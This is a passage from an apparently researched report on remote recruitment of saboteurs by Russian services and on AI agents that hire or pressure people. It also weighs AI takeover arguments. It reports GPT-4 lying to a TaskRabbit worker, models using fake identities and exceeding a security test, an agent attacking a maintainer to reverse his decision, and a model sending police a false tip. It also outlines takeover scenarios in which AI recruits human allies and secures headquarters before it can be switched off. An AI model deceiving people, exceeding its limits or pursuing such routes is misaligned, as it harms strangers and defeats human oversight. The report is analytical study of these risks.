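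Tusk told parliament that the suspects were two Ukrainian citizens who had long worked with Russian services. He said they had entered Poland from Belarus that autumn and returned there after the attack. According to Tusk, a court in Lviv had convicted one of them of sabotage earlier in 2025, and the other came from the Donbas, the region of eastern Ukraine that Russia partly occupies. The Kremlin dismissed the accusation as Russophobia.

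If Tusk was right, at least one of the men had experience, and both knew how to leave the country quickly. This fits ABW's claim that Russia now prefers experienced people. But two men are not a complex cell, and the public evidence doesn't show who hired them, whether a handler first found them online, or whether anyone trained them. Belarus, Russia's closest ally, is unlikely to hand them over, so there may never be a trial that could answer these questions.

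The attack is also not an independent test of ABW's report, because it falls within the two years the report covers and may be one of the events on which ABW based its conclusion. The attack does show more capability than the Lublin case, in which nobody attempted the derailment the handler wanted.

### The drone at Leipzig/Halle airport

The Leipzig attempt is a better test because it came three months after ABW's report. On the evening of 4 August 2026, a drone carrying explosives came down near Ukrainian Antonov cargo planes at Leipzig/Halle airport, a hub for supplies to Ukraine and for NATO transport flights, but did not explode. Federal prosecutors took over the case two days later, on suspicion of an attempted explosion and dangerous interference with air traffic, according to Express' *Anschlag durch „fremde Mächte“?* (2026). They said a cargo plane had probably also hit a second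 drone in the air.

On 1 September the German government blamed Russia, and ABC News' *Germany blames Russia for last month's attempted drone attack at Leipzig airport* (2026) gives its reasons. Interior Minister Alexander Dobrindt said the drone's configuration, explosives and detonator matched those in other Russian operations and in the war against Ukraine. He also cited intelligence that the people involved had acted for "Russian state entities", but named none. He said the device showed great technical skill, while the execution seemed to have been left to "low-level" agents.

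Germany closed the Russian consulate in Bonn, ended the contract under which the Russian House cultural centre in Berlin operates, and promised tighter entry controls for people from Russia. Russia shut the German consulate in St Petersburg and the Goethe Institutes, Germany's cultural centres. President Putin denied that Russia was involved and linked the accusation to Chancellor Merz's political difficulties, according to the Ukrainian news site h.ua.

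The first reports about the suspects were confused. RFE/RL's Russian service described a native of Russia with a Latvian passport and a man from Belarus with a Russian one. Later in September, the newspaper Welt am Sonntag, which had obtained investigative files, identified them as Oleg L., a Russian citizen, and Andrei K., a Belarusian. The Insider's *Suspect in Leipzig airport sabotage reportedly linked to Russian military intelligence* (2026) summarises the newspaper's findings.

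German security agencies believe Oleg L. is a GRU officer who oversaw the preparations and logistics. He flew into Berlin from Turkey and left for Serbia, and investigators think he is now in Russia. The agencies reportedly knew of his possible GRU ties when he arrived but did not put him under surveillance. If so, tighter entry rules would not have been enough, because Germany already had the information it needed to watch him.

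The evidence against Andrei K. is more concrete. Investigators found his DNA on an antenna used to control the drones, and it matched records in Finland and Lithuania. Finnish police had suspected him of theft, and he is a suspect in a 2024 arson attack on a hardware store in Łódź, Poland. The newspaper Bild also reported that DNA from the Leipzig investigation matched DNA from the 2024 fire at the DHL centre in Leipzig, but did not say whose it was. The match could link the drone to the parcel plot.

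In October, Dobrokhotov and Grozev (2026) reported in *The GRU's dud drone* that they had found direct proof of the GRU's role, which they said earlier coverage lacked. They also connected the plot to Belarusian criminals who worked for the GRU. No court has tested these claims. On 6 November, police were still looking for a third person, who had ridden around the area on an electric bicycle in a thick jacket and gloves at the height of summer. Police published an AI-generated picture of the rider, according to the German news agency report *Personenfahndung nach Drohnenangriff auf Leipzig/Halle* (2026).

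On present evidence, the plot combined an expertly made device, an alleged officer on the spot and at least one man with a suspected criminal past. This supports ABW's claim better than the railway case does. It also resembles the GRU's practice before 2022 of sending its own people. Dobrindt's remark about low-level agents doesn't contradict the allegation against Oleg L., because an officer could have arranged the equipment and left others to fly the drones.

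Nothing public shows how Andrei K. was recruited, though that is the part of the plot most relevant to remote recruitment. If he did burn the store in Łódź, somebody gave him a much harder job two years later, and the police had failed to catch him in between. A handler could have found him through an advertisement in 2024 and kept him because he proved reliable, so "disposable" and "professional" recruits may sometimes be the same people at different stages.

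The Leipzig attack failed despite better people and equipment than in earlier plots, which had failed because the amateurs involved lost their nerve or got lost. According to Welt am Sonntag, the plotters had three drones and lost two at takeoff, which is hard to reconcile with the prosecutors' early account of a collision in the air. The third drone reached its target, and investigators believe that only a faulty detonator prevented an explosion.

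### Offers of arson work in 2026

Cheap online hiring continued while these more elaborate plots were under way. The Insider's *Telegram recruiters seek saboteurs in EU countries, offering $3,000 for arson attacks* reports that Vot Tak's reporters posed as job seekers and answered advertisements for an "easy side job". In private messages, recruiters offered them arson and spying work in Lithuania, Poland, Latvia and the Czech Republic. One job in Lithuania offered $1,500 for burning a NATO vehicle, after the recruit had scouted the area around a training ground. The $3,000 offers covered Ukrainian organisations in Poland as well as Latvia. Possible targets in Poland also included cars, locomotives and communications towers. A recruiter told a reporter who claimed to live in Wrocław that the work could be done there too.

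The evidence that a Russian service was behind the offers is circumstantial. The recruiter in Lithuania also wanted information that would support a claim that Ukraine was launching drones from Lithuanian territory. A few days later, Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service accused Ukraine of planning to launch drones from the Baltic states. The timing suggests that the recruiter knew what the service was about to say, though he could have picked up an existing rumour. More than 80 percent of the accounts that posted the advertisements were tied to phone numbers from India, Iran and Arab countries, but this is weak evidence of who was paying for the advertisements.

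A second coincidence is weaker. A recruiter asked one reporter about buying components in the Czech Republic, and a month later somebody set fire to a factory in Pardubice that made drones for Ukraine. The Insider gives no evidence that the two are connected.

LRT's *Filming drones, burning jeeps in Lithuania* (2026), an English version of the investigation, calls the 20 million advertisements nearly identical, so they are not 20 million separate offers. They appeared in Russian-language chats in more than 25 countries, including Thailand and the United Arab Emirates. European researchers find a few attacks a month, so almost none of these posts can have led to one. The reporters took no jobs and received no money, so the prices are only what recruiters promised. One recruiter wrote, "Say you burned down a tank and I paid you 2K-2.5K dollars", presumably to get a false recommendation he could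 show other candidates.

Vot Tak reviewed Ukraine's 2026 verdicts and found that 19 of 25 sabotage convictions and 14 of 22 terrorism verdicts mentioned recruitment through Telegram, or 70 percent overall (33 of 47). This is the closest anyone has come to publishing a count of online recruitment, but Ukraine is at war, so the share can't be applied to Germany or France. The figures also don't show how many accomplices were recruited by a friend.

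In October 2026, intelligence officials told Sahuquillo that Moscow was still outsourcing much of its work in Europe, including by recruiting university students to gather information. This agrees with IISS's finding that most proxies are unskilled. The evidence suggests that Russia still recruits unskilled strangers for easy jobs and uses more experienced people for difficult ones.

### Why the method may have changed

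The simplest explanation is that strangers hired online proved too unreliable for hard targets. By the summer of 2024, the GRU's alleged handlers had seen Bardadim ignore instructions and a lost courier delay the parcel plot. Such faults matter little when the job is burning a van, but they can ruin an attack on an aircraft. Colonel Rafał Syrysko, the head of ABW, says that using criminals shortens the training, according to TVP Info, the Polish state broadcaster's news service. A service that had found amateurs too hard to train by message would want that. This explanation also covers why cheap hiring continued, since the easy jobs never needed better people.

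The FSB relies on criminal networks, which Western officials consider less effective for recruiting large numbers of people, according to Novinite's *Wagner Operatives Recruited to Carry Out Sabotage Across Europe*. A service that wants many small arson attacks therefore still has a reason to advertise for recruits.

Policing may have made amateurs harder or riskier to use, but there is less evidence for this. If arrests and warnings had made recruits scarce, handlers should be offering more money. In 2026 they offered $1,500 to $3,000 for arson in the EU, while Serhiy S. had been offered $4,000 for the paint factory in Wrocław and Bardadim €10,000 and a BMW for attacks on shopping centres. The comparison is crude because the targets differ and the sums are offers rather than confirmed payments, but these offers show no sign of a shortage. Police pressure could also have persuaded the services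 to entrust their most valuable operations to people less likely to talk.

A change of aims is the weakest of the three explanations. ABW says Russian services came to accept deaths, above all in plots that could have caused air or rail disasters. But the offer to derail a train dates from 2023 and the parcels that could have brought down cargo planes date from July 2024, both before most of the changes ABW describes. The services seem to have wanted serious attacks for some time and to have looked for people who could carry them out.

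Syrysko says that Russia uses large numbers of cheap recruits partly to "clog" Polish counterintelligence and distract it from more serious operations. They probably have that effect, since 48 new investigations in one year take up many officers. But he offers no public evidence that Moscow planned it, and recruiters who can post millions of advertisements for almost nothing would have reason to recruit in large numbers anyway.

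## AI systems that hire or prompt people to act, 2023 to 2026

In early 2023 a worker on TaskRabbit, a website where people hire others for odd jobs, solved a CAPTCHA for an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an American nonprofit, was testing whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself before OpenAI released it. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) describes the exchange. The worker asked, half joking, whether the customer was a robot. The testers had asked the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker provided the solution.

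GPT-4 could not use a web browser, so a researcher carried out its commands in one. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who examined ARC's account later that year, found that the testers had also given the model more direction than early news reports suggested. However, the model seems to have come up with the lie on its own. ARC found that this version of GPT-4 was not effective at the larger task of acquiring resources and copying itself.

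In the TaskRabbit test, people gave the model a task that led it to contact a stranger, but nobody seems to have told it to deceive him. Later cases also require separating what an AI was told to do from what it did unasked. A person who uses AI to recruit others is still the recruiter. An AI agent that hires somebody on its user's orders is closer to an intermediary, and only an agent that does so unasked is acting as an organiser. Most of the evidence so far concerns agents that were probably acting on their users' orders.

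### RentAHuman in its first weeks

RentAHuman, a marketplace where AI agents can hire people, opened on 1 February 2026. Software engineer Alex Liteplo built it in a day and a half and founded it with Patricia Tani, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*. An agent can search workers' profiles by skill, place and price, and can post jobs and pay for them. Within two weeks the site reported 539,000 registered workers.

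The site had far fewer jobs. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected all 303 offers that were publicly visible on 20 February. Of these, 99 (33 percent) had come through programmatic channels, which are built for software, instead of the ordinary web page. The site described the poster as "human" in 300 of the 303 offers, including all 99 of these, so workers had no reliable way to tell who or what was hiring them.

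A person can use the same programmatic connection as an AI, so Mehta and Deshkumar looked for further signs of automation. The busiest account posted 20 offers, typically 28 seconds apart, under three names, one of them "Claude". Some offers told workers to send their results to an address that exists only on the poster's own computer, which would make no sense to a human reader. These signs are good evidence that software posted many of the offers, but the software could have been a simple script, so they don't show that an AI decided what to ask for.

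The two researchers separately judged which offers were abusive and then sorted them into six classes.

| Class of abuse | Offers | Median pay per worker | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account fraud | 8 | $13 | Creating email accounts in bulk |
| Impersonation | 4 | $60 an hour | Attending job interviews under someone else's professional profile |
| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | $10 | Phoning a public library to confirm its opening hours |
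| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | Following an account, with room for 500 workers |
| Getting around login security | 1 | $60 | Helping with one-time passcodes |
| Referral fraud | 5 | $4 | Joining a cryptocurrency exchange through a referral link |

Most of the abusive offers paid less than $25. The study's summary gives that figure as the median price of this abuse, but it is the median for all offers on the site. The most explicit frauds appear to have been posted by people, since the offers involving bulk email accounts and job interviews were both posted through the ordinary web page.

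Some of the other offers classed as reconnaissance fit that label only loosely. One was for a photograph of a glacier with its location data. In another, an agent called "Clawdia" asked for someone to hand an item to a particular man outside a venue in Barcelona at an exact time. Mehta and Deshkumar present this offer as a complete route from software to physical action. *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, by the legal scholar Krook (2026), quotes the offer, which begins "My human David needs someone to meet him" and identifies the item as a cold Pepsi. The most worrying offer in this class was for a worker to find a named person in San Francisco and approach them face to face. Mehta and Deshkumar report no offers of sabotage, arson or violence.

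The six classes of abuse cover about 12 percent of offers on RentAHuman, which is not unusually high. Mehta and Deshkumar cite earlier research that found about 30 percent of jobs on Freelancer.com, an ordinary hiring site, were abusive. The definitions may differ, but the comparison suggests that RentAHuman's novelty was that AI systems could do the hiring, and that strangers were already willing to do dubious small jobs for people.

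Mehta and Deshkumar also tested seven simple screening rules, such as searching for phrases about creating accounts or for requests to move the conversation to another app. Together the rules flagged 52 offers, of which the researchers considered 51 abusive. However, the six classes contain only 35 offers, and the researchers don't explain what the others were. They also wrote the rules after labelling the same 303 offers, so they already knew what the rules had to catch. They acknowledge that a careful poster could evade the rules by rewording an offer. A job like the one the woman in Mykolaiv accepted would be even harder to screen for, because a request to deliver a bag looks harmless.

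Very few of the jobs seem to have been done. The 303 offers had room for 12,049 workers. The study gives conflicting figures for how many places were filled, but the highest is under 3 percent. Posters had marked 37 offers as completed, but 35 of those recorded no worker. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that posters were getting work without paying for it. One of the researchers applied for a job, followed an Instagram page as the offer asked and sent a screenshot, but was neither accepted nor paid. A single attempt can't show how common this was, and some posters may just have abandoned their offers. A reporter who tried the site for two days that month also earned nothing, according to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026).

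The median offer drew 29 applications, and a related post from the interview impersonator's employer drew 72. But applying takes little effort, and more than half of the offers date from the launch week, when many users were probably just curious. The study covers only two weeks on a new site. It shows that people will apply to work for an employer they can't identify, but provides very little evidence about what they would go through with.

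### What became of the marketplace

JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reports that more than 776,000 people had signed up for RentAHuman by July 2026, by the platform's own count. In early December RentAHuman claimed more than 787,000 profiles on its homepage, so growth had nearly stopped. The homepage does not show how many jobs people have completed.

The company joined the spring 2026 programme of Y Combinator, an American investor in start-ups, and has a team of three. It says on Y Combinator's *RentAHuman* page that it has arranged in-store photographs, collected data for robotics companies and taken part in an experiment with a laundromat managed by an AI. If that is accurate, AI agents are now getting some physical work done through the site, though the company doesn't say how much of the laundromat's management a person did.

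The site has also become less anonymous. At first it paid workers in cryptocurrency. The JURIST commentary reports that it now uses ordinary card and bank payments, and that it refused paid jobs to the lawyer writing the commentary because he was in Iran. According to Santa Cruz Works' *Rent-a-Human*, which cites WIRED, the company settles disputes by hand and offers paid verification to reduce scams. These measures address cheating between posters and workers more than the purpose of the jobs.

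RentAHuman's procedure resembles that of the Russian handlers. The customer sets a task, the worker sends proof, and the customer then approves payment. But RentAHuman holds the money until then, which should protect workers from handlers like the one who kept most of Vlad's $1,500. Because the company keeps payment records, it is a poor place to hire an arsonist. It would be better suited to the small jobs that precede an attack, such as photographing a building, because the worker and the company would have little reason to be suspicious.

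### Agents that acted on people unasked

RentAHuman provides only weak evidence of agents hiring people on their own initiative. An account called "Cursor Agent" posted seven offers for software and design work, apparently from inside a coding program, and Mehta and Deshkumar think the developer may not have known about them. Another agent offered $90 for the design of a robot shell and wrote, "I need a body." In either case, the agent could have been following instructions, or a person could have written the posts as a joke.

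There is better evidence that AI agents deceive or pressure strangers without being told to. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. It had been assigned to invent sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out (Williams, *The AI who sent a false report about a murder*, 2026). One page was a police site about unsolved murders, and the model wrote in the form that it might have information. The site's filter treated the message as spam, so detectives never saw it, according to Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026).

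The testers had let the model choose its own tasks on live websites, and nobody had asked it to send the police a false tip. The tip looks more like a failure to notice that the page was real and serious than an attempt to manipulate the police. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form among the unintended actions it covers, and says that all the cases it had found had minimal impact. The tip matters here because police officers act on tips, and if the filter had let this one through, a detective might have spent a day on it without knowing that a program had sent it.

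A more deliberate case came from a test in which Britain's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5, a more capable Anthropic model, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. The institute had left the model's internet access on, and the safeguards that normally limit hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Jet Radio 1400's *AI Agents Use Fake Identities In Security Test, Target Real People* (2026), a brief news item produced with the help of AI, adds that models from Anthropic and OpenAI used fake identities and tried to plant malicious code. If so, the models deceived strangers to complete a task that did not call for it, as GPT-4 had done with the TaskRabbit worker. This time,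 no tester had to carry out the model's commands by hand. The models did not hire anyone, though, and the aim was to get into computers.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used programming library, after he rejected code it had submitted. The attack was meant to make him reverse the decision. In the paper's simulated experiments, some models coached people to disclose confidential information.

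A chatbot can also encourage a person who is already planning violence. In December 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail told "Sarai", a companion chatbot he had created on Replika, that he was an assassin and meant to kill the Queen. Krook recounts that the chatbot called this "very wise" and told him he could do it. Police arrested Chail, who had a crossbow, in the grounds of Windsor Castle (Krook's paper wrongly places this at Buckingham Palace). The judge who sentenced him in 2023 found that the chatbot's encouragement was one reason he acted. Al-Sudani similarly encouraged Lutchman, who also had a history of mental illness. But al-Sudani wanted an attack and gave Lutchman a date for it, whereas the chatbot seems to have agreed with whatever Chail proposed.

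### Persuasion and payment

Krook argues that AI agents can persuade, deceive and manipulate people just as chatbots can, and that they can also offer payment. He cites an experiment in which an AI system threatened to reveal a user's affair, but a threat made in a simulation is poor evidence of whether an AI could persuade a real stranger to commit a crime.

An AI agent might not need to be very persuasive to recruit someone. Most of Islamic State's recruits were willing before a planner wrote to them, and many of Russia's needed only an offer of money. Software can already make such offers, as RentAHuman shows.

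The handlers in Ukraine who used romance worked more slowly. An AI companion could keep up that kind of attachment cheaply. Chail talked at length with one, Sarai, but there is no sign that anyone had set it up to recruit him, and he brought the plan to the conversation himself.

### Use by recruiters of saboteurs and terrorists

There seems to be no documented case of anyone using an AI system to recruit a saboteur or terrorist, or of an AI agent doing so by itself. None of the court records or case counts described earlier on Islamic State, Russian or Iranian recruitment attributes the recruiting to AI. Krook's paper on AI agents that hire people to commit crimes doesn't cite a real example either.

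The real cases that Krook cites are about planning. A soldier who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives and ammunition. CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, later tested ten chatbots by posing as people planning violence, and eight of them helped in more than half of their responses. An attacker who gets advice from a chatbot does not need a remote planner for that advice, but the chatbot has not recruited him, and he still carries out the attack himself.

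The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that none has occurred. Police usually recover the recruit's phone, not the handler's computer, and an AI-written message looks much like any other. Recruiters already automate some of their work. Privet Bot began with an automated menu, and the job advertisements that Vot Tak found were nearly identical, but ordinary software can do both. AI would be more useful for the next stage, when someone must answer each applicant in his own language, judge whether he is serious and check the video he sends. Some handlers may well already use it for translation, but no investigation has publicly shown this.

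### Who is liable when the worker does not know

If an AI agent hires someone who unknowingly carries a bomb in a parcel, English law already has a rule for the carrier, called innocent agency. An innocent agent is someone who is unknowingly used by another person to commit a crime, and the law treats that other person as the perpetrator. Krook illustrates the rule with an old case in which a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate part of it and gave the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder, but his wife was not guilty because she did not know about the poison.

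The rule works as long as someone is guilty. If a user tells an agent to organise a bombing and the agent hires an unwitting courier, the user is guilty, just as a human handler would be. The rule is harder to apply when the user asked for something legal. Krook imagines a user who tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and later discovers that it has set up a pyramid scheme and hired people on the freelance site Fiverr to run it. There may be no one to convict, because the user did not intend a crime, the developer did not foresee one, the workers may not have known what they were involved in, and the law does not recognise an AI agent as a person who can be guilty.

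Krook sets out five such scenarios and considers whether the user, the agent, its developer and the hired worker would be liable in each. Of the 20 outcomes, he finds one in which the party is clearly liable, ten in which liability depends on what the party knew or intended, and nine in which the party is not liable. This count overstates the gap in liability, because five of the nine concern the agent itself, which nobody expects a court to punish. For a victim, it matters whether anyone is liable, and in most of the scenarios someone could be.

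The gap is also narrow for most of the crimes in this history. The men who burned the Leyton warehouse did not know who wanted it burned, but they knew they were setting fire to a building. They would have been just as guilty of arson if Privet Bot had been an AI. The rule matters more for jobs that look innocent on their own. JURIST's commentary describes a hypothetical agent that splits the surveillance of one person into errands for different workers, each of whom notes a single fact, such as when somebody leaves a building. Human handlers in Kharkiv had already told teenagers that photographing air defences was a game.

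Krook wants users and hired workers to be strictly liable (without proof of intent) for risks that are common knowledge. He would make it a crime to knowingly bypass a model's safeguards, and would hold developers liable as companies for serious harm to the public. He rejects prosecuting the AI agents themselves, partly because a user could get around any punishment by opening a new account.

Krook cites the law on dangerous animals, which is a good precedent for holding users strictly liable because people who keep such animals choose to take the risk. Strict liability is harder to justify for workers, who can't see the whole plan and, on RentAHuman, couldn't even tell whether a person had hired them. It would also punish the people whom the innocent agent rule exists to protect. Even without strict liability, Amer Khayat, the unwitting courier in the Sydney plane plot, spent more than two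 years in prison before his acquittal.

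## Whether these cases support arguments about AI takeover

A common objection to warnings about AI takeover is that an AI system has no body, so it can't guard a building, carry a weapon or keep its own power supply running. Writers who take the danger seriously usually answer that people would do these things for it. Islamic State's plots and Russia's sabotage seem to support that answer, because in both cases people did dangerous physical work for correspondents they had never met. But the organisers also had armies, territory and money, which an AI system might lack.

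### The argument and the people who make it

In its simplest form, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An AI system could not take over without getting physical things done.
2. People will do those things in return for messages and money alone.
3. An AI system can send messages and obtain money.
4. Therefore, the lack of a body would not prevent an AI takeover.

The history of remote recruitment shows that people will do some physical tasks when they are messaged and paid. The argument about AI takeover also requires that they do the particular tasks a takeover depends on, reliably enough and without giving the plan away.

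Holden Karnofsky set out one of the fuller versions of the AI takeover argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), on his blog Cold Takes. He assumes that AI systems can do anything a person can do while working remotely from a computer, and that they work together to overthrow humanity. He leaves why they would do so to other posts. He estimates that whoever built the first such system could use the computing power that trained it to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That is 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. He compares them to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation over the internet, and thinks people would be right to worry about both.

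In Karnofsky's scenario, AI systems would use human allies to rent servers and acquire property. People could defeat the systems by shutting down the places where most of the servers are, so the systems would need property where they could run safely, which he calls "AI headquarters". They would win over the allies with deception, blackmail or sincere promises of good treatment later. The allies would rent and acquire everything in their own names, so the authorities would have trouble noticing anything wrong.

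Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. In the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that being on an internet-connected computer "isn't much of a limitation" for an AI. According to Books That Slay's summary, the book points out that computers already affect the world through money, people and machines, and that an AI could pay humans.

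*Memetic Judo #2*, a forum post, collects replies to the objection that an AI could not change the world without a body. It credits one to Karl von Wendt, who argues that by the same reasoning a dictator could not change the world either, because he can't invade other countries on his own. This is a good answer to the claim that power requires physical strength. But a dictator's soldiers know who he is, see that others obey him and expect punishment if they refuse. A handler on Telegram has none of these advantages, so he is a better comparison for an AI system that starts without power.

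Writers on AI takeover seldom compare AI systems to the recruiters in these cases. Karnofsky likens AI systems to rebels who avoid isolated attacks on a government, which would fail, and wait until they can win together. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) comes closer by arguing that an AI system outside anyone's control could copy the methods of rogue states, including theft and blackmail. But in its main scenario, the system gains a physical foothold by hacking humanoid robots, not by hiring people.

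Terrorism researchers have made the connection more often, though they mostly have in mind people who use AI. In *Virtual Plotters. Drones. Weaponized AI?* (2019), Gartenstein-Ross, Shear and Jones discussed Islamic State's planners and then "recruitbots", chatbots that employers use to find suitable candidates. They wrote that a violent group could use one to identify recruits or even make the first approach, which would help protect its human recruiters from arrest. They thought such groups would probably adopt chatbots, among other AI tools, within five years, but did not expect early attempts to work well.

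Those five years ended in late 2024, and *When AI Agents Recruit* (Yeo, 2026) still found no evidence that any organisation was using chatbots to radicalise people. In 2019 a company was already selling a chatbot that could talk to 5,000 users at once for $80 a month, so price was not the obstacle. Chatbots were poor at conversation in 2019, but they no longer are.

Yeo makes one of the few direct comparisons between an Islamic State recruiter and AI agents. Muhammad Wanndy, a Malaysian who had moved to Syria, became one of the group's most influential recruiters in Southeast Asia in 2015 and 2016 by building personal relationships with followers on Facebook and Telegram. This work is slow and hard to scale, and Yeo argues that AI agents could remove that limit. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* (2026) goes a little further and suggests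 that chatbots might guide attacks with no human involved. The chatbot would still be serving a terrorist group, whereas the argument about takeover concerns an AI system that serves nobody. Hardly anyone has tested that argument against these cases.

### How far a takeover would depend on recruits

Gaining control of human affairs would probably require physical force or the threat of it, but an AI system could act physically without recruiting strangers. Karnofsky expects that by the time a takeover became possible, companies and armies would have given AI systems control of many robots, vehicles and weapons. If he is right, the record of remote recruitment matters less, whether it supports or weakens arguments about takeover. It matters most for an AI system that has to start with only an internet connection.

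Estimates of how long AI systems will need people vary widely. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra says that AI will more likely than not be able to sustain itself without people within ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee puts the chance of this happening within 20 years at less than 10 percent, and his median estimate is 50 years. He found in his reporting on self-driving cars and delivery robots that practical obstacles in the physical world always take longer to overcome than people expect.

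If Lee is right, an AI system that took control this decade would need millions of people to keep power stations, mines and chip factories running. No handler has ever organised work on that scale by message, but employers do so with wages, managers and legal backing. Companies and occupying governments would therefore be better precedents for this stage than sabotage networks. If Cotra is right, recruits would have to do this work for a much shorter time.

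Michael Vermeer, who co-wrote a sceptical study from RAND, an American research organisation, wrote in Scientific American (2025) that an AI system would need four things to wipe out humanity. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of key physical systems such as nuclear launch systems, persuade people to help while hiding its actions for long enough, and keep going without people afterwards. Recruits are relevant to the third requirement. His team concluded that the attempt would fail if any of the four were missing.

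Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that gaining control is the decisive step, because people would probably not get it back and the AI system could take as long as it liked over everything else. This is a fair criticism of Vermeer's list when applied to takeover, since a system that ruled over living people could use their labour and would not need to survive without them. But a system that had not yet gained control would still need help and have to hide, and the recruitment cases are relevant to those parts of the list.

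### What strangers did, and what else the organisers had

The best evidence for the argument is that many recruits knew little about their employer. A German security source told OCCRP that low-level agents are "cheap, fast and safe" and often can't tell whether they work for organised crime or a secret service. Such recruits probably wouldn't notice if their employer were a computer program.

Pay was also low, and the people who gave the orders usually stayed out of reach. Nobody has publicly identified the person behind Privet Bot, for example. *A New Era of Russian Sabotage*, from KCSI, an intelligence research centre at King's College London, adds that hiring strangers widens the pool of possible recruits and so makes them harder to detect.

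But many recruits did know whom they were working for, and some of them might have refused an anonymous employer. Nobody knows how many would refuse to work for an AI system if they found out what it was. GPT-4 told the TaskRabbit worker that it was not a robot, which suggests that recruits might not find out.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that messages and money alone are enough. Islamic State and the Russian services used both, but they also had other advantages. Islamic State had its reputation. Emanuel Lutchman wrote to al-Sudani because he wanted to join the group, and an unknown correspondent with the same advice would have had nothing to offer him. The Russian services had experienced recruiters, including the former Wagner men.

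Lacking a reputation is less of an obstacle than it seems, because a correspondent can borrow someone else's. The 14-year-old who instructed Sevdet Besim did this, as did undercover officers who posed as members of Islamic State. An AI system could lie in the same way, and it would not need a new cause if it could claim to speak for an existing one.

Existing human ties are harder to fake. Daniil Bardadim got his work through a former employer, old shipmates helped move the contents of the parcels, and the Sydney plane plot began with a message from a brother. An AI system has no such ties. It could hire somebody who does, as Privet Bot did with Dylan Earl, but it would then depend on that person's judgement.

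Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues hold that strong attachments can also form between people who only exchange messages, and they borrow the term "remote intimacy" for this. They say that Islamic State's planners provided emotional support as well as tactical advice. This worked on people who were lonely or already committed, but it would be less useful for persuading someone like the retired helmsman in Riga, who helped because an old shipmate asked him.

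Supplies, such as the device that Islamic State posted to Sydney, are another difficulty for a software organiser. It could order legal goods from a shop, but it would have to find a supplier for anything illegal, and that supplier would be one more person who could betray it.

The recruits mostly managed only simple attacks, such as vandalism, arson or a knife attack. Investigators believe the GRU sent an officer to Germany to oversee preparations for the drone attack in Leipzig, which failed anyway. If messages and money had been enough for difficult jobs, Russia would have had little reason to send him, since it had plenty of both.

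However, this objection applies to some versions of the takeover argument more than to others. The human allies in Karnofsky's scenario rent servers and property, which is legal and easy, and people routinely do it for clients they have never met. Arson cases are a poor guide to whether a stranger would do this for an AI system, because the stranger would not have to commit a crime. The ordinary freelance market is better evidence, and it supports the argument. The sabotage cases count against scenarios in which amateurs have to seize or destroy something guarded.

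All the organisers also had a safe place to work from. Islamic State's planners worked from territory that the group held, and Russian handlers work from a country that won't extradite them. Karnofsky recognises that an AI system would need the same protection, which is why his scenario includes a headquarters. But to get a headquarters, the system would first have to recruit people while somebody could still switch it off. None of the precedents covers that stage, because none of the organisers had to go through it.

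### What an AI system could do better than a human handler

AI systems can obviously send messages, but how they would get money needs more explanation. Krook notes that an AI agent can pay people on a hiring site only if a user gives it a card number or login details. An AI agent acting against its user's wishes would have to misuse that access, steal money or earn it. Karnofsky thinks that AI systems could earn large sums through trading and research.

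The precedents suggest that an AI system would not need large sums to recruit people for attacks. If each of the 172 people in ICCT's data had received €10,000, more than most of them got, the total would have been about €1.7 million for a four-year campaign across Europe. This excludes equipment and handlers' salaries, but an AI system would not have to pay handlers. A shortage of money is therefore unlikely to stop an AI system that can do skilled work online.

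The strongest reply to the sceptics is that an AI system could run many conversations at once, in any language, at any hour. Islamic State seems to have lacked planners more than recruits, but an AI system that could plan attacks would not be scarce, because it could be copied. If the authorities shut down one copy, another with the same records could continue the conversation, whereas Hussain's contacts and standing were lost when he died.

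Constant attention could also prevent some of the failures. A handler who answered at once and could read a map might have guided the lost courier in the parcel plot to the right flat. Krook compares the AI organiser to the mastermind in a heist film, who may be the only one who knows the whole plan, and notes that the original plan in these films nearly always fails and the mastermind has to think of another. Improvising by message is hard when the person on the spot is incompetent or lies, as Khaled Khayat did about the bag at Sydney airport. Even an AI system that replied instantly would see only what its recruit chose to show it.

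Mehta and Deshkumar argue that the effort of finding accomplices has always limited physical attacks, because organisers had to look for them on criminal forums, in encrypted chats or in person. They compare sites like RentAHuman to bulk CAPTCHA-solving services, which let software pay people to read images. They think these sites could let software hire people for physical tasks in the same way. The comparison would be more convincing if more of the jobs on these sites had been completed. Physical jobs also differ from CAPTCHAs, which take seconds to solve and which the buyer can check at once.

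Using AI to make more offers would not necessarily produce many more attacks, since almost none of the millions of advertisements on Telegram can have led to one. AI could make more difference after people are recruited, by coaching them and keeping them from losing their nerve.

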